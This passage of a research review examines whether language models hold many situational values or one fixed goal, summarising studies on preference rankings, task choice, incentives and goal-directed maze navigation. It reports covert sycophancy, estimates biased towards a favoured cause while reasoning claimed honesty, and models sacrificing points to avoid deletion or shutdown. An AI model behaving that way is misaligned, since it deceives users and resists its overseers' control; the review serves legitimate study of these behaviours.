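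None of this is evidence for a fixed top-level goal, because someone with a hundred unrelated likes could also rank them consistently. Mazeika and colleagues did report one result that bears on whether models would protect their goals. Larger models tended to rank a future lower if it reversed their preference between two outcomes that they currently ranked far apart. However, the models were only answering questions, and an agent with many values would have the same reason to object to such a reversal as an agent with a single top-level goal.

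The method also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" may pick each half the time in either case. Thornley's test, which slightly improves one option, could tell them apart.

When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, the ranking predicted their choices less well. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their top-ranked option just over 60% of the time.

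### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model gives up nothing by saying that it prefers something. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models from ten providers carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a short or a long version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Other jobs were more creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models might pick the short version just to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative jobs that required the same amount of text.

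The models were usually more likely to choose the short version if the job was tedious. Among the nine models that always reason before they answer, the more capable ones were much more averse to tedium, and the correlation between capability and aversion was 0.83. Among nine that don't reason first, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance with so few models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one from the comparison group only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid displeasing someone by not answering. Models almost always preferred 20 questions designed to elicit the kind of writing they produce when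 they can write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays.

Many customers want models to do tedious work, so developers had no obvious reason to train models to dislike it. These preferences are therefore hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's claim that training removes every goal except the one behind the rewards. They may have survived for the same reason as the parcel robot's habit of keeping to the left. If a model rarely chooses its own tasks during training, disliking alphabetical sorting won't lower its score. They favour the view that training leaves a model with many values, although the researchers couldn't establish which stage of training produced these preferences.

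Coherence rose with capability here too. When models chose between questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to choose by position, which makes their choices close to random once the order of the options is shuffled. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. When models chose between samples of professional work, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

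Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, since choices that go in circles are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but the filtered figures are more informative about whether capable models have acquired a scale that weaker ones lack, because a habit of answering "A" could hide a weaker model's preferences.

### Fitting costs to medical decisions

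Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, set a harder test of coherence. They gave models details of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood complaints. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained all the decisions.

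Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is *p*, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4*p*. A consistent model would rule the illness out if *p* is below 0.125, diagnose it if *p* is above 0.5, and defer in between. A model that assigns the illness a probability of 30% and then diagnoses it is inconsistent with these penalties.

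The best-fitting costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The costs models reported when asked directly matched only 24% to 60%. Yamin and colleagues call the models' consistency substantial but imperfect, while Wang and colleagues describe the same results as showing only moderate coherence.

These percentages are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the other experiments, because the methods test different things. The ranking method gives each outcome its own average and variance, so it can use 1,000 numbers to fit choices among 500 outcomes. The medical method has only three costs, which must explain every decision when combined with probabilities that the model gave separately. A model can therefore fail the medical test by ignoring its own estimate of the risk, even if its preferences never form a cycle. The medical test can also be too easy to pass. Some models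 deferred in nearly every case, and a very low cost of deferral explains those decisions even if the models didn't weigh the risks carefully.

When the researchers included a probability in the question, the fitted costs matched 85% to 100% of decisions, but models now behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. Each set of decisions fitted a scale quite well, but the scale depended on the question.

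Other experiments found similar changes. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple games. Most favoured equal splits, and seemed to dislike inequality more than people do in similar experiments. But their choices moved towards the largest payoff when the researchers hid the social setting or adjusted the models' internal activity. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in tasks designed to reveal preferences with their choices in strategic games. In the games, the models gave less weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment. Inequality explained little of the models' behaviour in either setting, which is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for equal splits that Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues found.

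These results favour the idea that models have many values whose influence depends on the situation. They also fit a learned score that varies with the situation, as the parcel robot's scores did when its battery was low. They fit less well with one set of fixed exchange rates that governs every choice.

### Offering models what they prefer

If a ranking describes a model's preferences, the model might work harder for outcomes near the top. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or 1,000 from another. They fitted separate rankings for outcomes involving countries, religions, animal species and political policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for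 every model and subject.

The researchers then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese into English. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without being told which outcome went with each. The researchers showed them each pair in both orders and used the majority verdict.

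There were 75 comparisons for each combination of the seven models, four tasks and four subjects, or 8,400 pairs in total. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The researchers used the same tasks and judges to see whether anything else would change the quality of the writing.

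| What the first prompt had that the second didn't | How often the first entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A plain request for effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause that the sponsor would fund | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Asking for effort reliably improved the essays in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better than they usually did, and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes might not have been attractive enough to affect the writing. A larger gap in the ranking didn't produce a larger difference in quality, and even the chance to save 1,000 lives didn't lead to better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models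 reason before writing made no difference either.

This result is strong evidence against reading the rankings as lists of what models strive for. The test resembles outcome devaluation, and the models behaved like a rat that keeps pressing the lever for food it no longer wants. The result is also evidence against the rankings expressing a fixed top-level goal, because a wrapper-mind would use its writing ability to pursue that goal.

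The interval reaches 53.6%, so preferred outcomes might have a small effect, though much smaller than that of a request for effort. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have a goal that the researchers didn't ask about. Zhou and Ackerman note that they couldn't afford to test the latest frontier models and that preferences might matter in other settings.

Models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals, so a bad outcome can affect how well they write. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers chose. The models may have learned to respond to signs of harm without learning to respond to their rankings in general, as we would expect if different parts of training left behind separate tendencies.

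### Where preferences do change behaviour

Preferences have much clearer effects when a model gives advice. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models compare 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. All five models were also more likely to refuse to give advice when the pair included a recipient they ranked low.

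The match between the models' preferences and their advice is limited evidence, because asking a model which charity it prefers is almost the same as asking it which one to support. The refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models to treat recipients differently.

Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that did better answered 89.5% of questions correctly for its most preferred recipients and 88.9% for its least preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they used only ten recipients per model and could easily have missed a small effect.

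They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs a task done. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent answers without motivating anything. If the first explanation is right, preferences might matter more in models with less of this training. The second gives less reason to expect that.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found larger effects in a different kind of task. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user described a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million.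 The model's estimate fell from 54 million to 48, then 41 and finally 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning kept describing the figures as honest.

In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers told models to send money with a tool that always failed, and counted their attempts. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient themselves. This is the best evidence that a model's preferences can affect its effort, although a model might also give up sooner because a recipient seems suspicious.

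The difference from Zhou and Ackerman's result may come from how directly the model's act causes the outcome. An estimate of 36 million settles the bet, and a successful transfer delivers the money, but a better essay only raises the chance that a judge will pick it. Preferences may influence which answer or action a model chooses without making it try harder at a task whose result depends on someone else. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying only how directly the act causes the outcome.

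### When an instruction and a preference conflict

A language model might have one fixed top-level goal, following its instructions, even though the instructions themselves change. Experiments in which an instruction conflicts with one of the model's preferences can test this.

Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends who couldn't agree, and separately asked how much each model liked each activity. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between how much it liked an activity and how often it picked that activity was about 0.8, although random choices should have produced none. When the models could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlation almost disappeared for every model. When they could only read a clock, whose digits they could have used as random numbers, it stayed above 0.5 for four of the five models or settings.

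Some of this could come from the models trying to pick what would be best for the friends. But for most models, their own preferences explained the choices better than their answers about what would be best for the friends did. So preferences still influenced the choice when the models were told to be random, but not when a coin left no room for interpretation. If following instructions were the models' fixed goal, the coin shouldn't have been necessary, unless they were bad at being random and didn't notice the bias.

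In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told models to maximise their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3. Choosing 3 earned the most points, but it would also bring a threat to the model itself, such as deletion, shutdown, more human oversight or less computing power. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the size of the threat or benefit from 0 to 10 and repeated each question 50 times.

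If a model weighs points against deletion, it should take the points when the threat is small and give them up when it is large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, switching when the risk of deletion reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid even the smallest risk of deletion, but it showed no such response to shutdown. Opus 4.1 therefore seems more to have been reacting to one kind of threat than comparing threats and points on a general scale.

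The researchers tested eight models with six threats or benefits each. They classified only 5 of the 48 combinations as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak ones, and 26 as showing no trade-off. The count of 5 is probably too low, because a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step from 0 to 10 to count as coherent, and a small random reversal could disqualify them. In several of the "weak" cases, the share of choices for 3 ranged from 0% to 100%.

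The 26 cases without a trade-off are also hard to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues take them as evidence that the models lack a unified set of preferences, but a model that gave strict priority to its instructions to maximise points would always choose 3. Its choices would be consistent, like those of the robot that considered delivery times only to break ties. A model might also always choose 3 because it has no preference about shutdown or free time.

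A model might give up points to avoid deletion only so that it could keep earning points in later rounds, in which case everything it did would serve the goal in its instructions. To test this, the researchers told the models that this was the final round. The results didn't fit a purely strategic explanation. The experiment favours a patchwork of responses for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it leaves open whether models that never gave up any points had a single goal.

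### A model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model represents an outcome and acts to bring it about, which questions about deletion and donations can't easily show. They had one model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through mazes to a target square, a task in which they could calculate the best move. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model received a full map as text before each move.

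On the smallest mazes, 97.3% of the model's moves were among the best available, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It did equally well when the researchers rotated a maze, reflected it or swapped the start and the target. As the mazes became harder, its moves also varied more from one attempt to the next. If the model had been steadily heading for some other square, its mistakes would have been more consistent.

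The researchers then added a key and a locked door. The model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the target. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association persisted alongside the goal in the instructions and sometimes influenced the model's moves, as a cached score would.

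The researchers trained another network to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity, to test whether the model was pursuing the target as it understood the maze. The maps were rough, but they usually put the target within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best according to these maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map, so many mistakes may have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze.

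This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The real maze predicted the model's moves with about 87% accuracy across the five sizes, which was better than the reconstructed maps did. A wrong move can also match a rough map by luck, since there are only four directions and often more than one leads towards the target. The researchers tried to change the model's moves by altering the internal activity they had used to reconstruct the maps, but altering a single layer of the network had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once at certain points in the text, so they haven't shown that the model uses the map they reconstructed.

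The model could plan a detour to fetch a key it needed, which suggests that it represented the target and what stood in the way. But the target came from the prompt, so a different prompt could have replaced it. The model was also drawn to a key that didn't help it reach the target, which fits better with several influences on its behaviour than with a single goal that controls every move.
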